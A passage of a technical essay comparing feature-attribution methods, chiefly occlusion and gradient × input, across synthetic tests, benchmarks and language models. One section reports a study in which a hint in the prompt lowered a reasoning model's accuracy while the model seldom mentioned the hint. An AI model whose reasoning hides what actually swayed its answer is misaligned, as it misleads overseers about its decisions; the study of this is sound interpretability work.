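Step 3 matters even when test accuracy is high, because a network can predict perfectly on the test data without having learned the planted function. Suppose the planted function is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the two features are equal throughout the data. A network that computes $2x_1$ then makes no errors in training or testing. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion and gradient × input both give 2 and 0, which is correct for this network, but the planted answer is 1 and 1. A researcher who had not checked the network would mark both methods wrong and would mark as correct a method that returned 1 and 1, although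 that misdescribes the network. Inputs on which the features differ expose the problem, since at (1, 0) the network outputs 2 instead of 1.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends synthetic tasks because they avoid confusing the model's errors with the explanation's. This works only if the network has learned the task. For occlusion, the network must also compute the planted function correctly on inputs with a feature missing, and ordinary test data contain no such inputs.

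Researchers can avoid step 3 by taking the correct answer from the trained network itself. They alter the input in a controlled way and record how the score changes. An inaccurate network then doesn't invalidate the test, but the "known answer" now depends on the alteration they chose, and some attribution methods come closer than others to measuring the effect of that alteration.

### Networks that add and subtract

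In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on two very simple arithmetic tasks. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and use gates to control what stays in memory. Each step has two slots. At two random steps, the first slot contains a number and the second is zero. At every other step, the first slot is zero and the second contains a number that the network should ignore. The network has to output the sum of the two relevant numbers, $n_a + n_b$, in one task and their difference, $n_a - n_b$, in the other.

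For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks with a single hidden unit. Training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and test sequences had 13 or 14. For step 3, they kept only networks with a mean squared error below $10^{-4}$, or a typical error of at most 0.01 on numbers between 0.5 and 1 in size. To occlude a sequence step, they set its entire input to zero. The correct attributions are $n_a$ and $n_b$ for addition, $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for subtraction, and zero for all other steps.

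| Task | Method | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Share of attribution on the two relevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gradient × input | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 99.7% |
| Addition | Occlusion | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction | Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Subtraction | Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

Both methods pass on addition, but occlusion fails badly on subtraction. It puts 25.4% of its attribution on the two relevant steps, which is not much better than the 15% or so they would get if the attribution were spread evenly over 13 or 14 steps. The two occlusion values should also add up to the network's output, but their sum has a mean squared error of 0.05. A method that returned zero everywhere would have done slightly better, since the mean square of $n_a - n_b$ is about 0.042.

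Arras and colleagues conclude that occlusion is unreliable on this task. They suspect that the networks get "confused" when a relevant number is occluded, because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers. Occluding any number, even an irrelevant one, also creates an all-zero step, which never occurred in training because every training step contained one number with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

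The arithmetic supports a different verdict on the method. Occlusion is an exact difference between two outputs of the network:

$$\text{occlusion of } n_a = f(\text{full sequence}) - f(\text{sequence without } n_a)$$

Occlusion subtracts the network's output with one step missing from its output on the complete sequence. The output on the complete sequence is $n_a - n_b$, to within the small error that the researchers checked. So if occluding $n_a$ gives a result other than $n_a$, the output without it cannot be $-n_b$. The same argument applies to $n_b$ and to the irrelevant steps. Occlusion therefore correctly measured how these networks respond to missing numbers. The networks had learned the planted function only on complete sequences and did not subtract when a number was missing.

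Gradient × input does well in this test because it never runs the network on an incomplete sequence. It takes the slope at the actual input, where the network does subtract, and extrapolates it to zero. That gives the correct attribution for the planted function but not for the trained network's response to a missing number. To make the test fair to occlusion, the researchers would have needed to include incomplete sequences in training, or at least extend step 3 to them.

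### Recovering the weights of a linear model

Steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary for a regression model because its formula is already known. The tester must still choose whether slopes or contributions count as the correct answer, and that choice alone can decide the outcome.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure. Each method fits a linear function $g$ to the model $f$ on altered copies of the input and reports the weights of $g$. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what $g$ has to match.

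| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Input plus vanishingly small random noise | Slopes of the score |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes of the score |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Change in score as each feature's multiplier changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Change in score as each feature's multiplier changes |
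| Occlusion | Input with one feature set to zero | Drop in score |

Integrated Gradients shows how this works. Multiplying the input by $\xi$ and differentiating with respect to each feature's multiplier gives $x_i\,\partial_i f(\xi x)$. The weights that minimise the average squared distance to these values are simply their averages:

$$w_i = x_i\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\partial_i f(\xi x)\big]$$

Since $\xi$ is uniform between 0 and 1, this is the formula for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. If the range of $\xi$ shrinks towards 1, the result is gradient × input.

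Occlusion fits the scheme less well because $g$ has $N$ weights and only $N$ drops to match, so it can match them all exactly, whatever the model is. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), $g$ reproduces both single-feature drops but predicts a drop of 2 instead of 1 when both features go to zero. A perfect fit on occlusion's altered inputs is therefore no evidence that a linear function describes the model well.

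Han and colleagues then propose testing each method on a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the fitted function should be the same as the model. Methods that add continuous noise pass because they return $w_i$. Methods that multiply the input, including occlusion, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, fail because they return $w_ix_i$.

Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country's population, economy and health. On 100 randomly chosen test points, slopes and SmoothGrad gave attributions close to the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave attributions close to each weight times its input. A logistic regression on home-loan applications gave similar results, so Han and colleagues recommend slopes, SmoothGrad or C-LIME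 for continuous data.

The methods that fail this test are still accurate, however. Anyone who has $w_ix_i$ and the input can divide by $x_i$ to get $w_i$, unless $x_i$ is zero. Han and colleagues note that a small change to what $g$ has to match would let the multiplicative methods recover $w$. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the change is to leave out the multiplication by the input. The test therefore distinguishes methods that return slopes from methods that return contributions, and passing it is a disadvantage for a user who wants to know how much each input contributed to a predicted total.

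They give a stronger reason to distrust occlusion on continuous data, which concerns nonlinear models. For $f(x) = \sin(wx)$, occlusion compares the score at $x$ with the score at 0 and ignores everything in between. At $x = 1$, both scores are 0 when $w$ is $\pi$, $2\pi$ or $3\pi$, so the attribution is 0 in all three cases. Occlusion therefore cannot distinguish these models from one another or from a model that is always zero. Their slopes at $x = 1$ are different: $-\pi$, $2\pi$ and $-3\pi$ respectively.

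Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, also use weights as the correct answer. They trained logistic regressions on three datasets (banknote images, breast-cancer measurements and diabetes risk factors). They then computed the rank correlation between the weights and each method's attributions, which is 1 if the two rank the features in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. LIME and a related method, SILO, fit local linear models.

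| Dataset | Slope | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

The column of perfect scores follows from algebra. In a logistic regression, the slope of the probability in feature $i$ is $w_i$ times a positive factor that is the same for all features, so ranking features by slope gives the same order as ranking them by weight. Potyka and colleagues point this out. The results for LIME and SILO are more informative, since those methods estimate the slopes from samples and can get them wrong. For example, SILO gave negative values to two breast-cancer features with large positive weights.

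SHAP measures contributions relative to average inputs, so correct contributions need not have the same order or signs as the weights. Potyka and colleagues say that SHAP's attributions look random and do not seem to reflect the features' true effects. In their diabetes example, body mass index has a weight of 2.855, while SHAP gives it −0.006 for the first test patient. But one would expect a small negative contribution if the patient's index were slightly below average.

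They did not test occlusion, but we can work out how it would do. Occlusion returns $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ when applied to the logit, and it ranks the features in the same order when applied to the probability, because the logistic function is increasing. In the investment model, the weights are 1.05 and 10 and the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so occlusion's rank correlation with the weights would be −1, the worst possible score, even though it gets the contributions exactly right.

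### Image parts with controlled influence

No formula gives the correct attribution for each pixel of an image, but researchers can control which parts of the image can influence the score. In DiFull, a test from Rao and colleagues (2022), some parts cannot affect the score, so a correct method must give them zero attribution.

Single-pixel occlusion and gradient × input both pass such a test by definition. If the score does not depend on a pixel, its slope in that pixel is zero and replacing the pixel leaves the score unchanged, whatever the baseline and however nonlinear the rest of the network. Occlusion with a larger square can fail if the square covers both pixels that affect the score and pixels that don't, because the method attributes the square's effect to all of them. LIME can also fail because it fits its weights to a limited number of random samples.

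This kind of test can detect false credit but not missing credit. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), gradient × input assigns $x_2$ zero credit, although removing $x_2$ reduces the score from 1 to 0. To catch that error, the test must include parts that influence the score and some measure of how much they do.

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, provides a known answer. It consists of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts such as beaks, feet, tails and wings, and each of its 50 classes is a particular combination of parts. To find how much the wings influence a model's score, the researchers generate the same scene without them, so that the background appears where the wings were, and measure the drop in the score.

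The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a familiar input, whereas a sequence with a missing number was new to the LSTMs. The measured drop is therefore less likely to come from the altered image being unfamiliar. But the correct answer comes from occluding a whole part, and occluding one pixel at a time need not reproduce it. If a wing still looks like a wing with any one pixel missing, occluding each pixel alone may have almost no effect, even though occluding the whole wing has a large one.

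### One level down or a whole part removed

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend the FunnyBirds idea to tables, black-and-white silhouettes and time series. In all three, the correct answer is the change in the trained model's output after an intervention. They argue that a model's errors therefore do not invalidate the test. This matters for their time-series model, whose F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) is only 0.63.

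The table has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A row belongs to the positive class if

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6$$

A ReLU network with three layers of 128 units learned this rule with an F1 score of 0.98. The researchers obtain a feature's correct attribution by lowering the feature one level, for example from 0.50 to 0.49, and recording the drop in the output. For the silhouettes, they instead set all the pixels in one part of the bird to zero.

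They compare each method with these answers by means of an overlap score:

$$\text{SIM}(e, g) = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

where $e$ is the method's attribution and $g$ the correct one, both expressed as shares of a total. A perfect match gives 1.

| Method | Table: feature lowered by one level | Silhouettes: whole part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (absolute value) | 0.980 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 |
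| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 |

On the table, the slope appears to be far better than every other method. But the definition of the correct answer largely explains its lead. For a step as small as one level,

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The factor 0.01 is the same for all features and cancels when the values are converted to shares. The correct answer is therefore nearly the slope, measured with a small step instead of by backpropagation. A similarity of 0.980 mostly confirms that these two ways of computing a derivative agree.

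Integrated Gradients used a zero baseline, so it measured contributions over a much longer distance. Replacing the network with the linear score $0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.125x_3$ at the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) shows how much this alone can worsen the results.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after lowering by 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| As a share | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Contribution from a zero baseline | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
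| As a share | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The overlap is 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.68. On this model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and gradient × input all return the exact contributions, so each would score 0.68. A score of 0.642 on the trained network is therefore not evidence that Integrated Gradients is wrong.

On the silhouettes, the correct answer is no longer close to a slope, and the gradient method loses its lead. The difference between the mean scores, 0.378 and 0.380, is meaningless because both have standard deviations of about 0.43 across images. That is close to 0.49, the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38, so many images must score near 0, others near 1, and few near the mean.

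Some of the low similarity may come from the researchers spreading a part's influence evenly over its pixels. If a two-pixel part accounts for the whole score, the correct answer is 0.5 for each pixel. A method that returns 0.9 and 0.1 has the right total for the part, but its overlap with the correct answer is only 0.6. Adding up the values within each part before comparing them would remove this penalty.

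The ranking also depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest overlap in the table above, but it comes first on a second measure, of whether a map gives higher values to the relevant regions than to randomly chosen places. A random map would score 0.5 on this measure. LIME scores 0.932, the slope 0.500 and Integrated Gradients 0.510. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's score to its first step, dividing the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background.

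### When the correct answer favours a method

The objection to such tests is that they are circular, because the definition of the correct answer determines which method wins. Defining it by the effect of removing features is nearly the same as defining it as occlusion, and using the model's weights or the effect of tiny changes to the input similarly favors the gradient.

The linear example shows that the objection can be entirely right. If we keep the same model, input and methods but define the correct answer as the effect of setting a feature to zero, the scores swap, with occlusion now getting 1 and the slope 0.68.

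Han and colleagues found the same effect on a small neural network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. A method does well if the change is small. When they set these features to zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the slope and SmoothGrad were best. They concluded that the type of alteration "directly determines explanation method performance".

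This happens because, in a linear model, setting feature $i$ to zero changes the score by $w_ix_i$, while adding noise $\varepsilon$ changes it by $w_i\varepsilon$. The first change is large for features with large contributions, and the second for features with large slopes. Two gradient methods, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, agreed with occlusion in this experiment. The methods therefore differ by whether they measure contributions or slopes, which looks like a difference between occlusion and gradients only when the slope is the only gradient method tested.

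Arras and colleagues tested their methods on film reviews by deleting the words that each method ranked highest and measuring the fall in the classifier's accuracy. Because this procedure closely resembles occlusion, they set the score for occlusion of the predicted probability at 100% and the score for random deletion at 0%. Gradient × input scored 66%. Occlusion therefore did much better than gradient × input when the known answer was the effect of deleting words, although it had done much worse when the answer was a planted difference.

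Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no choice of definition makes one method best in every case. A linear explanation that fits a nonlinear model well on one set of altered inputs must fit badly on some other set, and how badly depends on how far the model is from linear. Take the score $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is then flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient describes the score as a constant 1. This is exact for every $x$ above 1 but off by 1 at $x = 0$. Other lines are closer at 0 but less accurate elsewhere, and every straight line is off by at least ¼ somewhere between 0 and 2. For a linear model this minimum error is zero, so the theorem imposes no limit.

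Circularity is a serious flaw in a study that claims to find the best method overall, but it matters much less if the researcher has fixed the target in advance. Suppose a user wants to know the effect of removing each pixel from a 100 × 100 image but can't run the model 10,000 extra times. Testing occlusion against removal would be pointless, since occlusion is correct by definition, but testing gradient × input is useful because it measures the error of a substitute that needs much less computation.

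The same reasoning applies to the gradient. Potyka and colleagues define a faithful attribution as one that predicts the change in score for a small step, with an error that shrinks faster than the step itself. They prove that only the gradient qualifies, which follows from the definition of a derivative. For neural networks they then use the gradient as the correct answer, though they acknowledge that whether attributions should represent the gradient is "a philosophical question". Their comparison of LIME with the gradient still shows how well LIME estimates slopes, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 on the three datasets.

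A researcher can also test both methods against a quantity that neither computes directly, such as the effect of removing two features together. On the product $x_1x_2$, this test shows that both methods double-count the joint effect. Comparing the methods only with each other would miss this error because both make it.

### Benchmarks with and without a correct answer

Rankings in public benchmarks depend on these choices, which often go unmentioned. OpenXAI (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, uses the weights of a regression model as the correct answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise it and several similar benchmarks because the correct answer is the same for every input. A fixed answer is appropriate for the slopes of a linear model, which never change, but wrong for contributions, which depend on the input and the baseline. For example, the second investment contributes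 −20,000 dollars for an investor who puts less into it than the typical customer does. A benchmark that compares the sign of this contribution with the sign of the weight, 10, would count it as an error.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject judging explanations by comparing them with correct answers or by testing how a model reacts to altered inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) similarly criticises tests that alter inputs in the neighbourhood of real data, describing them as "simply encoding a particular choice of sensitivity analysis". Rawal and colleagues instead propose AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its $n$ highest-ranked features alone predict the model's output.

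AXE avoids the circularity described above because it uses neither slopes nor removals, but it also makes a choice about what an attribution should mean. The brain-signal model $f = x_1 - x_2$ ignores the third sensor, $x_3 = z$, yet its output always equals $x_3$. So $x_3$ alone predicts the output perfectly, and neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ does so alone. With $n = 1$, AXE would therefore give its best score to an explanation that ranks the unused sensor first. Like the pattern method, it would then be locating the signal rather than describing what the model uses.

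The disagreement is about more than the choice of $n$. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* lists the principles behind AXE, and one of them is that the evaluation of an explanation should not depend on how the model behaves away from real data. In the example, real data always satisfy $x_3 = x_1 - x_2$, so a second model, $f = x_3$, gives the same output as the first on every real input. At the input (4, 3, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion and gradient × input both return 4, −3 and 0 for the first model and 0, 0 and 1 for the second. The two models differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, and under this principle that difference should not affect how an explanation is judged. But that difference is what matters to an auditor who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks.

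Rawal and colleagues report that AXE can detect "fairwashing", in which someone presents an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. The three-sensor example suggests that detection could be difficult when a model relies on a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, and another feature is almost a copy of it. An explanation that lists the copy instead would predict the output nearly as well. Occlusion would distinguish the two features, because changing the copy would leave the score unchanged.

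## Measuring agreement on trained networks and language models

Most trained networks have no known correct attribution to test against, but researchers can still run both methods on the same inputs and measure how closely the results match. This gives an idea of what a user loses by computing gradients instead of occlusion. Published results range from near-perfect agreement on a shallow text network to about nine shared words out of 20 on a medical classifier. They vary partly because the networks differ and partly because researchers set up the comparison differently.

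### Making the two lists comparable

The two methods can be compared only if they attribute the same score, such as the same logit, to the same features. Suppose occlusion covers a 10 × 10 patch of an image while gradient × input returns one value per pixel. The researcher should add up the hundred pixel values before comparing, because on a linear model their sum exactly equals the occlusion value of the patch. The pixel values must keep their signs, since 3 and −2 add up to 1 but their absolute values add up to 5.

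The baseline is easy to overlook because standard gradient × input uses a baseline of zero. If occlusion replaces a pixel with grey or a word with a mask token, the gradient must instead be multiplied by the difference between the original input and its replacement.

Features that already have their baseline value are best left out of the comparison, because both methods always give them zero. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black, so with a black baseline the two methods would agree on most pixels whatever the network computes.

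### What each agreement measure misses

Suppose the two methods return these attributions for the same five features:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 30 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient × input | 60 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

Four common measures give very different verdicts on this pair:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0 |
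| Overlap of the three largest values, ignoring sign | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | 1 of 5 |

Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Here it is high because feature A is much larger than the rest, so the wrong signs on the other four features barely lower it. It also ignores scale, so it does not penalise gradient × input for giving A twice the correct contribution.

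Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, so swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether their values are large or negligible. If gradient × input gave A a value of 5 instead of 60, the rank correlation would still be 0, while the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.46. Rank correlation also depends on the signs of the values. If the features are ranked by absolute value, the two lists have the same order, and the rank correlation rises from 0 to 1.

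Top-k overlap counts how many of the k largest features the two lists share. It is useful when a person will look only at the highlighted words, but it ignores the order within the top k and everything outside it. Researchers often report it as the Jaccard index, the number of features in both top-k sets divided by the number in either. The overlap expected by chance depends on k and on the length of the input, so an overlap of 5 means little when k is 7 and there are only ten features.

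Sign agreement treats a contribution of 0.001 like one of 1,000. Many features have effects close to zero, where a tiny error can flip the sign and lower agreement. Features at their baseline can inflate agreement if two zeros count as a match. Adding five of them to the example would raise sign agreement from 20% to 60%.

None of the four shows how large the error is, which matters to someone who wants contributions in the units of the score. One can measure this by dividing the sum of the absolute differences by the total absolute occlusion. In the example this is 50/40, or 125%. By this measure, gradient × input did worse than returning zero for every feature, which would have given 100%.

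### The Sensitivity-n experiment

The main early experiment is from Ancona and colleagues, who used it to see how far trained networks depart from the linear case in their Proposition 4. For a given input and a given $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features. For each set $A$ they computed two numbers, the sum of the attributions and the change in score when the whole set goes to zero, and then took the Pearson correlation across the 100 sets:

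$$\text{corr}\Big(\sum_{i \in A} a_i,\; S(x) - S(x_{[A \to b]})\Big)$$

They averaged this over about 1,000 inputs and repeated it for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features. The networks covered several tasks:

- handwritten digits (MNIST), with a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four kinds of activation function;
- small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with a simple convolutional network;
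- ImageNet photographs, with the much larger Inception V3;
- film reviews (IMDB), with a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM.

When $n$ is 1, the change in score is single-feature occlusion, so the first point on each curve is the correlation between a method's attributions and occlusion. For occlusion, this is 1 by definition. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation then fell steadily as $n$ grew, because the summed effects of removing features separately became a less accurate estimate of the effect of removing them together. On the simple networks, the correlation stayed rather high even for medium-sized sets.

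In some cases, such as the fully connected digit network with tanh units, gradient × input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods. Ancona and colleagues take this to mean that the slope at the input was close to the average slope over the occlusion step. Methods that average slopes, such as Integrated Gradients, can be further from occlusion than gradient × input, even though they describe large sets of features better.

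On the shallow film-review network, all the methods coincided, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network behaves almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context. A perfect correlation is good evidence that features do not interact, but it does not rule out curvature, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. On a sum of squares with a zero baseline, for example, gradient × input doubles every contribution, yet the correlation is exactly 1 for every $n$. To rule out curvature as well, a researcher has to compare the sizes of the attributions.

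The results on Inception V3 were much worse. All the gradient methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and their maps contained fine-grained noise that was absent from maps made by occluding larger patches. A single colour value in a photograph usually has a tiny effect, so some of the wrong signs probably belong to features that hardly matter. But a user who reads red areas as evidence for the class and blue areas as evidence against it would still be misled.

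### Disagreement among six methods

A low agreement figure is hard to interpret when the methods being compared measure different things. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem, and later papers often cite it as a reason not to rely on a single method.

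Sarpong and Commey's summary does not break the figure down by pair of methods, so it does not show how well occlusion agrees with gradient × input. A low median also does not necessarily mean that the networks are very nonlinear. If some of the methods return slopes and others return contributions, they can disagree completely even on a linear model, as in the investment example.

### From a token to a vector

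Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score has a slope with respect to a pixel's value but not with respect to a token, because nothing lies halfway between "liver" and "heart". The model first uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score is a smooth function of those numbers, so backpropagation returns one slope for each of them.

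To get one attribution per token, we can treat the numbers in its embedding as a group. Let $e$ be the embedding of the actual token and $e'$ that of the baseline. The first-order estimate of the change in score is

$$f(e) - f(e') \approx \sum_{k=1}^{d} (e_k - e'_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_k} = (e - e') \cdot \nabla_e f$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding and all the other tokens stay fixed. Gradient × input for a token is therefore a dot product, the slope vector times the change in embedding. Some software reports the length of the slope vector instead, which loses the sign and is no longer a contribution.

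A small example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the score is linear, $f = e_1 + 3e_2$. A word's embedding is (2, −1) and the mask token's is (1, −1).

| | Score | Occlusion | Slope × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual word, (2, −1) | −1 | | |
| Mask token, (1, −1) | −2 | 1 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1 |
| Zero vector, (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1 |

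Because the model is linear, the two methods agree exactly when they share a baseline. But a common set-up uses different baselines, since occlusion replaces the word with a mask while gradient × input multiplies the slope by the word's own embedding. The scores here would then be 1 and −1, with opposite signs even though the model is perfectly linear.

### Deleting, masking and replacing a token

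There are several ways to occlude a word, and they can produce different attributions. An example is occluding "not" in the sentence "The film was not good" when the model rates how positive a review is.

| Method | Resulting sentence | Matching gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The film was good | None |
| Mask | The film was (mask) good | Slope × (word − mask) |
| Replace | The film was very good | Slope × (word − replacement) |

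Deleting "not" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. It also moves every later word forward by one position, which changes other features, so no change to the embedding of "not" can reproduce the deletion. Masking "not" keeps the positions but makes it unclear whether the film was good. The effect of replacing "not" depends on the new word, since "very" reverses the meaning while "hardly" would barely change it.

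Another problem with masking is that the mask token may be unfamiliar to the model. The usual chatbot-style language model learns to predict the next token, and its training data contains no masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, that is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so it learns that a mask means "no information at this position". The developers claim that this makes the baseline familiar by construction, but it does not make the model any more linear between a word and the mask.

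One can also avoid choosing a particular replacement by averaging over all of them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the model's response $r$ fixed and compare its probability under the full prompt $p$ with its average probability when one prompt token can be anything in the vocabulary:

$$A = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\,\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ in place of the token})}$$

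The weight $B(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$ at that position, given the rest of the prompt. The score is negative if the typical replacement makes the response more likely than the actual token does. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused answer to one prompt that began with "Passage", and the second half of that word got a negative score. The model assigned a higher probability to the ending of "Sentence" there. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the prompt to begin with "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

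This definition treats predictable words very differently from masking. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, with weight $B$, so the denominator is at least $B \times \Pr(r \mid p)$ and

$$A \le -\log B(\text{original token})$$

If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% certain, an attribution that averages over possible replacements can be at most 0.01 for that token, however much the response depends on it. Masking the token could still change the response a great deal, especially in a model that handles masks poorly. Both results are valid, because averaging measures how much information the token adds to its context, while masking measures the effect of leaving its position without a word. A gradient with the mask as its baseline can approximate only the effect of masking.

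Shilpika and colleagues also ran ordinary occlusion and gradient × input on six small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts. They scored each method on how well it predicted the effects of changing tokens, but did not correlate the two methods' attributions. Similar scores would not show that the attributions are similar, because two methods can be equally accurate on average and still highlight different words.

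The same prompt can produce slightly different log-probabilities each time it runs on a graphics processor, especially in 16-bit arithmetic. This affects occlusion in particular because it subtracts the result of one run from another, so its smallest values may be only rounding noise. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how large a difference has to be before its sign is meaningful.

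### Integrated Gradients and ablation in two language models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on two current language models under well-matched conditions, although its features are not words. The paper studied how a hint in the prompt affects a model's reasoning. The models judged who was at fault in descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a hint that the writer was at fault. The hint lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, although the model seldom mentioned it.

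To locate the effect, they trained a small module that adds a vector, called an edit, to the model's internal state halfway through the layers, at every token position. The edits are meant to make the model behave as if the suggestion had been added to the prompt or removed from it, while the response text stays fixed. The score is how much closer the edits bring the model's next-token probabilities to those it would have under the other prompt.

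They then explained this score in two ways. For Integrated Gradients, they scaled all the edits together from zero to full size in 16 steps. For ablation, they set one edit to zero, left the others in place and reran the later layers, which is single-feature occlusion with an edit as the feature. Both methods used the same score, features and zero baseline. For Integrated Gradients, the table shows the median over sequences of the rank correlation with the effect of ablation, computed over ten edits per sequence. As a control, Im and colleagues also correlated the effect of ablation with the length of each edit vector, which requires no gradient.

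| Model | Integrated Gradients | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

On Gemma, Integrated Gradients clearly adds something beyond the rule that bigger edits have bigger effects. On DeepSeek, that rule alone gives much of the same agreement.

Five of the ten edits had the largest Integrated Gradients values in the sequence, ignoring sign, and Im and colleagues picked the other five at random from the rest. Suppose the five large values are all positive, ablation also ranks those five above the random ones, and the order within each group is pure chance. The expected rank correlation would then be 6.25/8.25, or about 0.76, which is higher than either result in the table. (The numerator is the variance of the ranks between the two groups, and the denominator is their total variance.) A correlation of 0.58 or 0.68 is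 therefore good evidence that Integrated Gradients can pick out the edits that matter, as Im and colleagues conclude, but it may provide little information about the order among them. Ten edits chosen entirely at random would probably have given a lower correlation.

Im and colleagues tested only Integrated Gradients, so we can't infer from their figures how gradient × input would have performed. Testing it would have required just one gradient per sequence, computed at the full-size edits. The results also don't carry over directly to input words, because the edits come from a trained module that reproduces only part of the suggestion's effect (48% on DeepSeek, by their measure).

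### Occlusion and gradient × input on DeBERTa-v3

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares occlusion and gradient attributions for input tokens. The version of DeBERTa-v3 tested, a language model with about 400 million parameters, sorted medical abstracts into five categories without any training on the task. It did this by judging whether each abstract implied descriptions such as "cardiovascular disorder affecting the heart or blood vessels".

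Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues picked one correctly classified abstract per category, ran five attribution methods on it, and took the 20 tokens with the largest absolute values from each method. The methods were occlusion, gradient × input, SHAP, LIME, and attention weights multiplied by their gradients. For each category, the table gives the Jaccard index between occlusion and gradient × input, the average index over all ten pairs of methods, and the share of abstracts that the model classified correctly.

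| Category | Occlusion and gradient × input | Average of all pairs | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 86% |
| Digestive | 0.24 | 0.30 | 77% |
| Nervous system | 0.29 | 0.24 | 75% |
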